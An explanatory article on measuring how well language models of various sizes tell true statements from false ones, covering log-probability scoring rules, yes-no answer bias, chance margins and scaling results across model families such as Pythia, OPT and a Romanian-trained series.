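# How Well Language Models of Different Sizes Tell True Statements from False Ones

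## What it means for a language model to tell true from false

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are the whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks in the model's fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models.

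OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early and much-studied language model, only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Nobody had labelled the sentences in that text as true or false. GPT-2's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, repeats OpenAI's warning that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction". Still, people write that the capital of Poland is Warsaw far more often than that it is London, so a program that predicts text well should favour the true statement to some extent. Researchers can measure how far it does so and how much that depends on the model's size.

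### From the next token to the whole sentence

The basic quantity is the probability of one token given the text before it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call it the fundamental unit of a language model's computation, and anyone with access to the model's output layer can read it off directly. To get the probability of a sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The product of many small numbers soon becomes awkwardly tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

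log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

In an example with invented numbers, the first five words of "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and "The capital of Poland is London" contribute −18 to the sum, and a model then gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.04 and "London" 0.005. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −3.2 and −5.3, so the true sentence scores −21.2 and the false one −23.3. Even the true sentence has a probability of less than one in a billion, because there are so many possible sentences. Its low probability is therefore not a sign of doubt, and the raw score of a single sentence is almost no evidence of whether the sentence is true.

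The difference between the two scores is more useful. The first five words are the same in both sentences, so their terms cancel, and what is left is that the model gives "Warsaw" eight times the probability of "London". (If the sentences end in a full stop, that adds a term to each. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which scores factual claims by their probabilities, also counts the marker for the end of the text. These last terms depend on which city came before them and so don't cancel exactly.)

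A minimal pair is two sentences, one true and one false, that are identical except for one content word or phrase. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The paper explains that the false version replaces a word rather than adding "not" because negation changes the number of tokens and shifts the position of every token after it. Negation also has its own effect on the model's internal state, which would mix with any effect of truth.

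Pairing matters because probability depends on much besides truth. Rare names, long sentences and odd phrasing all lower it, so a true sentence about an obscure village may well score below a false one about London. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding point about grammar. It argues that probability and grammaticality are distinct, and its theory predicts that probability will separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones poorly unless the strings come in matched pairs. Even a matched pair doesn't remove every other influence, since "London" is a more common word than "Warsaw".

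### Three tests of one fact

A simple fact like this consists of a subject (Poland), a relation (has as its capital) and an answer (Warsaw). Researchers have three main ways of testing whether a model has learned such a fact.

The first is forced choice. The researcher gives the model "The capital of Poland is", compares the probabilities it assigns to "Warsaw" and "London" as continuations, and counts the more probable one as its choice. The model doesn't generate any text. With the numbers above, it chooses correctly. A forced choice can have more than two options. For example, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes comparing "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is".

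In a true-false judgement, the researcher asks the model a question such as "Is Warsaw the capital of Poland?" and records its yes or no. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that a model can fail by rejecting the correct statement or by accepting the incorrect one. A fair test also includes questions like "Is London the capital of Poland?", because otherwise a model that says yes to everything would get a perfect score.

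In a free recall test, the model has no options to choose from. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) let a model continue a prompt such as "The capital of Poland is" for up to ten tokens, always taking the most probable next token. They then check whether the output contains an accepted name for the right city.

Fouilhé and colleagues also use the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", which Yu, Merullo and Pavlick introduced in 2023. It looks much like these tests, but it measures whether the model follows the text in the prompt or what it retained from training. A model could answer "London" there and still give "Warsaw" the higher probability when the prompt doesn't include the false statement.

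### Why one model can pass one test and fail another

Suppose the invented model also gives "a" a probability of 0.12 and "the" 0.09 after "The capital of Poland is", both well above the 0.04 for "Warsaw". Free recall takes the most likely token at every step, so the output might begin "a city in the south of" and fail the check because it doesn't contain "Warsaw". The model would then fail free recall even though it passes the forced choice with the same prompt and probabilities.

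Hu and Frank (2024) make this point more generally in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Both tests draw on the same probability distribution, but a forced choice requires only that the correct answer be more probable than the other listed options, while production requires that it be more probable than every other continuation. When the answers are single-token names, a model that gives "Warsaw" the highest probability of any next token must also rank it above "London", so it passes both tests. A model that fails to produce "Warsaw" may still pass the forced choice. Vicidomini therefore treats the share of facts that a model completes correctly as a lower bound on the share it knows, because a model may know a fact but continue the text in another way.

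The true-false judgement can't easily be ranked above or below the other two because it uses a different prompt. To pass it, a model has to interpret the question, use what it has learned about Poland, and answer "yes" or "no". Hu and Levy give an example from grammar, where one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote that phrase to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but training doesn't guarantee this. Similarly, a model may give "Warsaw" eight times the probability of "London" and still answer "yes" when asked about either city.

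A model might also recognise an answer that it couldn't have supplied. Davidson and colleagues note that judging a statement means choosing between two short answers, whereas producing a name means finding it among the whole vocabulary, sometimes over several tokens. The difficulty of judging depends on the false candidate. In their example, a model judging proposed capitals of France can reject "Banana" much more easily than "London".

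Hu and Frank use "task demands", a term from child psychology, for the extra work a test requires beyond the ability being studied. For example, a toddler may look at the right object long before being able to name it. Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would most hinder models with few parameters or little training. If so, the choice of test changes how much size appears to matter, and a small model that does poorly on a demanding test may still have learned the fact being tested.

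How a model was trained also affects which test suits it. Developers usually build a model in two stages, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, calls pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason. The resulting post-trained model often has "Instruct" in its name. Forced choice on plain sentences suits base models because it relies on the next-token prediction they were trained to do, while a question in words suits post-trained models because they have practised answering. Some developers publish both versions at the same size, as Alibaba did for most of its Qwen3 models, so researchers can see what post-training alone changed. Fouilhé and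 colleagues give both versions identical plain text, without the special formatting that chat models normally receive, so that a difference in score can't come from a difference in prompt.

### Parameters and the range of sizes

Parameters are numbers inside the model, and training sets their values. They start out random. The developers feed text through the model, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After a very large number of these steps, training stops and the parameters stay fixed. They are all that the finished model retains of its training text. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size.

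Parameter counts are slightly ambiguous. OpenAI first reported 117 million parameters for the smallest GPT-2 and later corrected the figure to 124 million, so both numbers appear in the literature for the same model. Counts also vary with whether they include the embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, which takes up a large share of a small model's parameters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports about 85 million parameters outside the embeddings in its 160-million-parameter model, a little over half the total, and 11.3 billion in its 12-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the total. It recommends the count without embeddings for most analyses. A difference of 20 or 30 million parameters between two of the smallest models may therefore mean very little.

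These are the models that mark the two ends:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Year of paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 40 gigabytes | 2019 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 2 trillion tokens | 2025 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 300 billion tokens | 2023 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | about 2 trillion tokens | 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion tokens | 2024 |

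Larger models exist; the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. Most of the evidence comes from models whose parameters anyone can download, because scoring "Warsaw" against "London" requires the model's probabilities, and companies that offer their models only as an online service often withhold them. OpenAI, for example, removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

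### Why a family makes the better comparison

The table shows why the effect of size is hard to isolate. From GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 70B, the parameter count grows more than 500-fold. The training text grows even more, from about 10 billion tokens (40 gigabytes at roughly four characters per token) to 15 trillion. If the larger model does better on capitals, the reason may be the extra parameters, the extra text, or better text. *Small Language Models* (2024), a survey of models under 4 billion parameters, found that newer models tend to have more training tokens, so the effect of release date is also hard to separate from the others. Release date also has a direct effect, because some facts stop being true. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina, who were football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. No model can have learned of that loss from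 text written before the match.

*L20-Edu-135M* (2026) compares three models of about 135 million parameters whose developers trained them on 13 billion, 600 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Because the models are equal in size, any difference in their scores must come from something else.

The usual remedy is to compare models within a family, a set of models in several sizes that one developer releases together and trains in much the same way. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical ability across languages, arranges its models in a grid of families and sizes because the architecture, the mix of training data and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) stay fixed within a family while size varies. Measurement quirks stay fixed too. If a family's tokenizer splits "Warsaw" in two, or its models tend to begin an answer with "a city", that affects every size.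 Vicidomini argues that such a bias cancels out in comparisons within a family but not across families.

Pythia allows the cleanest comparison between sizes, because Biderman and colleagues trained all eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens each. In other families, training varies along with size. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, trained their models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 2, 4 and 11 trillion tokens respectively, with different mixtures of data, so a comparison between those three sizes is partly a comparison of training. They also note that Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting parts from an 8-billion-parameter model and training what remained to imitate larger models, so the 1B and 8B models differ in how they were trained as well as in size.

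Few model families cover the whole range of sizes. GPT-2 stops at 1.5 billion parameters and Pythia at 12 billion, while Llama 3.1 starts at 8 billion. Meta's older OPT family runs from 125 million to 175 billion, but most studies that need both small and large models have to combine families. *Shades of Zero* (2025), for example, combined GPT-2 and Llama 3 to cover 124 million to 70 billion. Combining families shows the overall trend, but working out how much of it is due to size requires measuring how performance changes with size within each family.

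### The two questions

One question is how steeply and evenly accuracy on true-false tests rises between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters, and whether the answer is the same for all three kinds of test. The other is whether a model at the bottom of that range, about the size of GPT-2 small, can pick the true statement from a pair more than 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

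When a researcher compares a model's scores for "Warsaw" and "London" after "The capital of Poland is", the model can't look up the answer or find it in the prompt, so any preference must come from its parameters. If a model with only 124 million parameters favours true statements, some trace of the facts must fit into a very small space, unless the preference has another source, such as how common the words are. If accuracy keeps rising as parameters are added within a model family, that would suggest that facts take up space in the parameters. Finding which part of the network stores them requires examining its internals.

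## How true-false accuracy is scored and where chance lies

The answers "Warsaw" and "London" are easy to compare because each is probably a single token. But if a tokenizer splits "Ouagadougou", the capital of Burkina Faso, into four tokens and leaves "Lagos" whole, a researcher has to compare a product of four probabilities with a single probability. There are several rules for doing this, and the answer that scores higher can depend on the rule.

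### Scoring the text of an answer

Call the question, or the opening of the sentence, q, and call the answer a. The simplest rule is the summed log-probability, added up as before but over the answer's tokens alone:

sum = log P(a | q)

Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so the sum tends to favour short answers. The per-token mean corrects for this by dividing by n, the number of tokens in the answer:

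mean = log P(a | q) / n

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes the same rule as taking the nth root of the answer's probability, which ranks the answers the same way. A common variant divides by the number of characters.

Length isn't the only distraction. A name that people write often, like "London", has a head start after almost any opening. The PMI score (short for pointwise mutual information) removes the head start by subtracting the log-probability that the answer has after a neutral prompt u, such as the bare word "Answer:":

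PMI = log P(a | q) − log P(a | u)

What remains is how far the question itself raised the answer's probability.

The table shows these rules applied to two pairs, using invented log-probabilities. After the neutral prompt, these are −12 for Ouagadougou, −9 for Lagos and −10 for Accra.

| Opening | Answer | Each token | Sum | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Burkina Faso is | Ouagadougou (true) | −3.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −3.4 | −0.85 | −0.31 | 8.6 |
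| | Lagos (false) | −2.9 | −2.9 | −2.90 | −0.58 | 6.1 |
| The capital of Ghana is | Accra (true) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.50 | −0.30 | 8.5 |
| | Ouagadougou (false) | −5.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −5.4 | −1.35 | −0.49 | 6.6 |

In the Burkina Faso pair, Lagos has the higher sum but Ouagadougou has the higher per-token mean. The two scores also disagree on the Ghana pair, where the sum is right. Once a model has written the first piece of "Ouagadougou", the last three are almost certain, so their log-probabilities are near zero. Including them in the mean makes it understate the model's uncertainty about the first piece.

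The other two rules get both pairs right, but only because of the numbers chosen. With other numbers, PMI can overcorrect. An answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gains 6.9 points, while an answer that rises from one in a thousand to one in ten gains only 4.6, although the second is far more likely.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared all four rules on 15 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. No rule was best in every case. The paper's proposed evaluation standard uses PMI for benchmarks whose options contain unusual phrases, such as "Whirlpool bath" instead of the more likely "Bathtub", and the per-character score for most others. For BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, it uses the plain log-probability, since "yes" and "no" are single tokens and dividing by characters would favour "yes" just because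 it has one more letter. On each benchmark, the recommended rule scored on average within 1.1 points of the best rule for each model.

A difference of about one point matters little when the models being compared are 20 points apart, but smaller effects can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight post-trained models before and after compression, which saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely. One test, HaluEval, pairs a correct answer with a made-up one. On the same 2,000 items, compressing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points under the per-token mean, but by 0.8 points under the sum, which is indistinguishable from noise. Abbas and colleagues advise researchers to report results under more than one rule and save the raw score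 of every option so that others can apply different rules.

When the true and false answers in a minimal pair have the same number of tokens, the summed log-probability and the per-token mean always rank them the same way. PMI may still rank them differently, since one word can be more common than the other.

### Scoring one claim under two labels

All of these rules need a false answer to set against the true one. A researcher who has only a single claim can keep the claim fixed and vary the text before it. *Truth in Contrast* does this with pairs of opening lines such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". For a claim y of L tokens, the contrastive score is

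E(y) = [log P(y | "true" opening) − log P(y | "false" opening)] / L

averaged over five wordings of the openings. A rare name or an awkward phrase lowers both terms, so much of its effect cancels. Bayes' rule then turns the score into a probability that the claim is true:

P(true | y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(E(y) + α))

Here α is the logarithm of the ratio of true to false claims in the collection, which is zero if there are equally many.

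Suppose an eight-token claim scores −30.2 after the "true" opening and −29.4 after the "false" one. The difference of −0.8 counts against the claim. Dividing it by eight gives −0.1, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.475. Without the division, the probability would be 0.31. Averaging over tokens therefore moves the stated probabilities closer to 50%.

The main alternative to the contrastive score is P(True), a more direct measure that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers show the model a statement, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of the answer "True". This probability can be low because the model puts much of its probability on continuations other than "True" or "False". A normalised version corrects for this by dividing P(True) by the sum of P(True) and P(False).

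*Truth in Contrast* tested both methods on the Multilingual True-False data, which has 48,680 short statements in eight languages about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and came in base and post-trained versions. The paper reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. AUROC is similar to pair accuracy, but it compares each true statement with every false one, not just its own partner. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

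In English the contrastive score reached 0.778, the normalised P(True) 0.744 and the unnormalised P(True) 0.618. Across all eight languages the first two were nearly equal, at 0.689 and 0.694. Most of the contrastive score's accuracy came from comparing the two openings, since the claim's log-probability gave 0.631 after the "true" opening alone and 0.603 after the "false" opening alone. Surprisingly, the claim's log-probability with no opening reached 0.725 in English. A sentence's raw probability is usually poor evidence of its truth, but these statements are short and each deals with a single fact, so differences in length and style probably obscure the signal less.

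Post-trained models did slightly worse than base models here, even when the prompt asked for a verdict. With plain prompts, the normalised P(True) fell from 0.782 in base models to 0.751 in post-trained ones, and the contrastive score fell from 0.736 to 0.678.

The contrastive score was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely matched the share of claims that were true. Its average gap was 0.115, against 0.206 for the normalised P(True). Part of this advantage came from Hindi and Thai, where the contrastive score could barely separate true claims from false ones and its probabilities stayed near 50%. Its gap grew to about 0.4 when one kind of claim greatly outnumbered the other and the formula still assumed equal numbers.

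Using any of these scores to label a claim true or false requires a cut-off, and the obvious cut-off can be badly placed. A model can rank true statements above false ones fairly well and still put too many of both on the same side of the cut-off. *Truth in Contrast* adapted an earlier method called Gen-Z as a baseline. Gen-Z also compares a claim's probability under the two labels, but it labels the claim true whenever the probability is higher under the "true" label. It was right about 65% of the time in English.

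### Models that lean towards yes or no

The same thing happens when a model answers in words. *KG-FPQ* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) took facts from a database, such as John Lennon's death in New York City, and made false versions by swapping the answer. It asked one true question and six false ones about each fact, such as "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?", and told the models to reply only "Yes" or "No".

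Llama-2-13B-Chat correctly answered only 19.1% of the true questions about art, 39.5% of those about people and 34.3% of those about places, all well below the 50% expected from guessing. On the false questions, it scored between 82% and 99.5%, depending on the subject and the kind of error. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards answering "no". Without such a bias, a model that didn't know the facts would score about the same on true and false questions. The gap appeared even though they asked every question three times and took the majority answer. Baichuan2-13B-Chat, a Chinese model of the same size, showed the opposite bias, towards "yes".

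The remedy is to compute accuracy separately for true and false statements and then average the two figures:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true statements accepted + share of false statements rejected)

A model that always says "no" gets ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%. One that says "yes" at random 30% of the time gets ½ × (30% + 70%), which is again 50%. Applied to the art questions, with the six kinds of false question averaged, the formula gives these figures:

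| Model | True questions | False questions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 19.1% | 95.2% | 57% |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 90.2% | 53.6% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 64.9% | 95.9% | 80% |

On true questions alone, Baichuan2-13B-Chat would beat GPT-4 by 25 points. The balanced figures are approximate because Zhu and colleagues asked a model the false questions about a fact only if it had answered "yes" to the true one. Llama-2-13B-Chat's 95.2% is therefore based on about a fifth of the facts.

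Accuracy over all the questions pooled together would have been no better a measure than accuracy on one kind alone. There were six false questions for every true one, so a program that always printed "No" would score 86%.

Models can be biased towards either "yes" or "no", so no single correction suits them all. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes-no questions with neutrally worded ones offering options A and B. In English, the yes-no wording produced between 31% and 203% more answers equivalent to "no" in the five models tested, which included Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) also found a bias towards "no" on plain questions in every combination of model and language, though its size varied and it often reversed when the question contained a negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*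 (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no", with extreme cases among current models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates three influences on a yes-no answer: the model's verdict, its bias towards the word "yes" or "no", and its bias towards whichever option the question lists first.

Balanced accuracy puts chance back at 50%, but a model biased towards one answer can still score near chance when it separates true statements from false ones well. On a test with equal numbers of each, a model that says "yes" to 1% of the statements accepts at most 2% of the true ones, so its balanced accuracy is at most 51%. The same model might give every true statement a higher probability of "yes" than any false one, and its AUROC would then be 1. A researcher who can read the probabilities should therefore report AUROC as well, or move the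 cut-off for a "yes".

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses a stricter measure, the lower of the two accuracies, because an average can look respectable when one is near 100% and the other near zero. By that measure, Llama-2-13B-Chat would score 19.1% on art.

### Letters or text

Multiple-choice tests raise a similar problem. A question in ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, asks what the Earth's core is mainly made of and offers basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the cloze format, the researcher scores each option's text separately with one of the rules above, so the model's input doesn't include "basalt" when the researcher scores "iron". In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model's choice is the letter with the highest probability after "Answer:".

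The two formats can give very different results. Gu and colleagues found that Pythia-1B scored 24.0% on ARC-Easy with letters, about what guessing gives with four options, and 63.4% in cloze. Pythia-6.7B did no better with letters, at 24.9%, although it reached 72.6% in cloze. The much larger Llama 3 70B did better with letters, scoring 93.7% on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 69.0% in cloze. Accuracy therefore rises much less with size in cloze than with letters, where the small models appear to have learned no science.

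Which format gives the higher score also depends on the kind of question. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families on eight benchmarks in both formats. On MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% in cloze. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible next sentence of a short text, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% in cloze.

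Lee and colleagues explain the difference by what each task requires. A question that begins "Which of the following" or includes "None of the above" makes little sense unless the model is shown all the options. Other items ask the model to continue a text, which it is trained to do throughout pre-training, and adding answer letters only makes this harder. "The capital of Poland is" is a text to continue, so by this explanation cloze should suit it. Putting up to ten worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps but usually didn't close them.

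Reordering the options most clearly shows what goes wrong when small models answer with letters. HaluEval always lists the correct answer first. Abbas and colleagues found that SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% on it with letters in that order and 0.5% when they reversed the order, because it picked the first option almost every time. The average of the two scores is 49%, close to the model's 47.6% in cloze format. TinyLlama-1.1B preferred the second option, and its score rose from 18.8% to 80.2% when the order was reversed. A single run could therefore have made either model look very good or very bad, depending on the order. The usual safeguard is to rotate the options so that each appears once in every position, and to average the results.

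Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied how two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, handle letters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to identify the winning option. Right after the last option, the probes could identify it in the middle layers, but near the point where the answer begins, they could do so only in later layers.

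Those probes might have been detecting either the option or its letter, so Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters while leaving the options in the same order. At the end of the list, the probes still tracked the position of the winning option but no longer its letter, while near the answer they tracked the letter but not the position. The models apparently select an option first and then match it to a letter. Wong and colleagues also copied activations along the probes' directions from one run into another, and the effects on the output supported this two-stage account.

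If that account holds for smaller models, it explains how one can be at chance in one format and above it in the other. Such a model may have learned that "iron" is a likely answer, which is enough for cloze, but not how to connect that answer to its letter, so it defaults to a particular letter or position. This is an inference, because nobody in these studies looked for the two stages in a model of 135 million parameters, but it fits how the skill appears during training. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B-0424's letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already informative.

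Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can answer by letter. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B did better on ARC-Easy with letters than in cloze format, while TinyLlama-1.1B, with twice the parameters, fell to chance with letters. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both formats for every model and keeping the better score. That is fairer than using one format for all models, though it slightly raises the score of a model that is guessing. On 1,000 four-option questions, the better of two independent random scores averages a little under one percentage point above 25%.

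### The chance level and its margin

With k options, a model that guesses at random is right 1/k of the time, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/k over the questions. Using these figures as the baseline assumes that no fixed rule does better than guessing. On BoolQ, about 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" scores about 62%. Pythia-1B's best score on BoolQ in the study by Gu and colleagues was 56.8%, which is above the 50% expected from guessing but below the score from always answering "yes".

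A guessing model won't score exactly 1/k on any particular test, just as 200 tosses of a coin rarely give exactly 100 heads. The number of lucky hits follows the binomial distribution. For a test of n questions with chance level p = 1/k, about 95% of guessing models will score within

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For two options and 200 questions, the square root is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, and the margin is 6.9 points.

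| Questions | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% ± 9.8 | 25% ± 8.5 |
| 200 | 50% ± 6.9 | 25% ± 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 50% ± 3.1 | 25% ± 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 50% ± 2.2 | 25% ± 1.9 |

A model that is only guessing could plausibly score 55% on 200 pairs, but is very unlikely to do so on 2,000. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many. The number of pairs matters most when testing the smallest models, whose scores are likely to be at most a few points above chance.

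The formula assumes that the answers are independent of one another. They aren't if a set of 2,000 questions asks about 200 facts in ten wordings each, since a model that happens to favour the right answer in one wording will probably do so in the others. The true margin for such a set may be closer to 6.9 points than to 2.2.

A score clearly outside the margin rules out luck but not other explanations. If the false answers tend to be rarer words than the true ones, a model that never learned the facts can still have a pair accuracy above 50%. Measures such as family share, which compares the true answer with every false one the test could have generated, are meant to expose this weakness.

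More scores also fall outside the chance range by luck as the number of tests grows. If 20 models all guess on ten two-option tasks, about ten of the 200 scores will fall outside the 95% range, five of them above it. Each of those five would look like a discovery if it were reported alone. Abbas and colleagues faced this problem when they examined 80 changes in calibration after compression. The 95% interval excluded zero for 11 of the changes, but about four would do so by chance, and the 11 were split almost evenly between improvements and losses.

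The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 200 tests, the 5% becomes 0.025%, and a model must score about 54.1% on 2,000 pairs, instead of 52.2%, to count as better than guessing. On 200 pairs, it must score about 63%. Abbas and colleagues used Holm's method for their accuracy comparisons. It applies the same strict limit to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the rest, so it misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni's.

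## How accuracy changes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters

The cleanest measurement of the effect of size uses questions from a Romanian quiz show. In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) trained five base models, ranging from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, on the same 131 billion tokens of Romanian text, in the same order and with the same tokenizer. Differences in the amount or quality of training text therefore can't explain why a larger model might answer more questions correctly.

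### Five models trained on the same text

The test has 1,000 questions from the Romanian edition of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, each with four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. Rotaru used the cloze format and counted the answer with the highest per-token mean as the model's choice. The second column of scores below comes from repeating the test with answer length measured in bytes (roughly, characters) instead of tokens.

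| Parameters | Quiz accuracy, per token | Quiz accuracy, per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.9% | 36.7% |
| 560 million | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.6% | 56.4% |
| 3.2 billion | 61.4% | 66.6% |
| 6 billion | 65.0% | 68.3% |

Accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A straight line fitted to the per-token scores rises 19.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size and accounts for 97.5% of the variation among the five scores. A line fitted the same way to the per-byte scores rises about 21.5 points.

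The gains between individual sizes are less even. The per-token score rises by about 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the two smallest models, 30 between 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, and 13 between the two largest. Each score has a margin of about 3 points either way, and Rotaru trained each size only once, so the slower rise at the top may be chance. The per-byte scores of the two largest models differ by only 1.7 points, well within the margin.

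More training didn't make up for a lack of parameters. The 160-million-parameter model reached 34–38% accuracy early on and stayed in that range, even though it kept getting better at predicting text in general. By the end, it had been trained on 791 tokens per parameter, compared with 22 for the largest model. In all five models, tens of questions, and sometimes more than a hundred, switched between right and wrong from one saved version to the next, even when the total number of correct answers hardly changed. Rotaru warns against reading these switches as forgetting, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores.

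Accuracy rose with size in all twelve of the quiz's topics. It rose by 25.7 points per tenfold increase in size in history and 22.3 in geography, but only 13.1 in science and technology, where the scores fit a straight line poorly. Some topics have few questions, so small differences between topics mean little.

Some of the quiz questions may have been on web pages in the training text. All five models were trained on the same pages, but part of the larger models' lead could come from memorizing more of the quiz itself.

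### The same trend in older families

Neurograf covers only one language and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Two older studies tested English models over a wider range of sizes. Their absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest, but both studies included several sizes from the same model family.

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) tests 22 models on 7,731 facts from Wikidata, a public database. The facts cover 60 relations, such as a country and its capital. For each fact, the researchers wrote one sentence per possible answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and counted the sentence with the highest summed log-probability as the model's choice. Each fact has about 23 possible answers on average, and random guessing is right 4.7% of the time.

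The design removes some easy ways to score well. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the same one. The researchers also dropped facts whose subject gives the answer away, such as which company makes the Apple Watch.

Meta's OPT family rose at every step:

| OPT model | BEAR accuracy |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 16.4% |
| 350 million | 19.6% |
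| 1.3 billion | 31.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 37.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 43.8% |
| 13 billion | 45.4% |
| 30 billion | 47.9% |

The gain was about 15 points per tenfold increase up to 1.3 billion parameters and 17 from there to 6.7 billion, but only about 6 from 6.7 to 30 billion. GPT-2 went from 13.5% in its smallest version to 26.2% at 1.6 billion. (Wiland and colleagues list the smallest GPT-2 at 137 million parameters, a third figure for the model that OpenAI puts at 124 million.)

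Six of the 22 models were masked language models, which learn to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. They did slightly better for their size than models that predict the next token. BERT, the best-known masked model, scored 18.4% in its base version, which has 109 million parameters. Its large version has three times as many but scored only 19.9%, the smallest gain from size in the study. XLM-RoBERTa, a masked model trained on many languages, scored only 14.3% with 561 million parameters. Wiland and colleagues suspect its multilingual training put it at a disadvantage on facts that are mostly about English-language subjects.

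Some models' accuracy depended heavily on how a sentence was worded. On questions about capitals, the accuracy of BERT's base version fell by about 80% when the sentence said that a country "has its governmental seat in" a city. The Llama 2 models showed no such drop. The published scores average three wordings of each relation, which limits the effect of any one poor wording.

The FACTOR test covers larger models. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues introduced it in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023). Each model received the opening of a passage from a real document and four versions of the next sentence. One version is the original. OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote the other three by making small changes that made the sentence false, such as moving a judge's appointment from 1985 to 1987. The version with the highest mean log-probability per token counts as the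 model's choice, and guessing gives 25%. The test has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news articles and 236 from experts' answers to questions in their fields.

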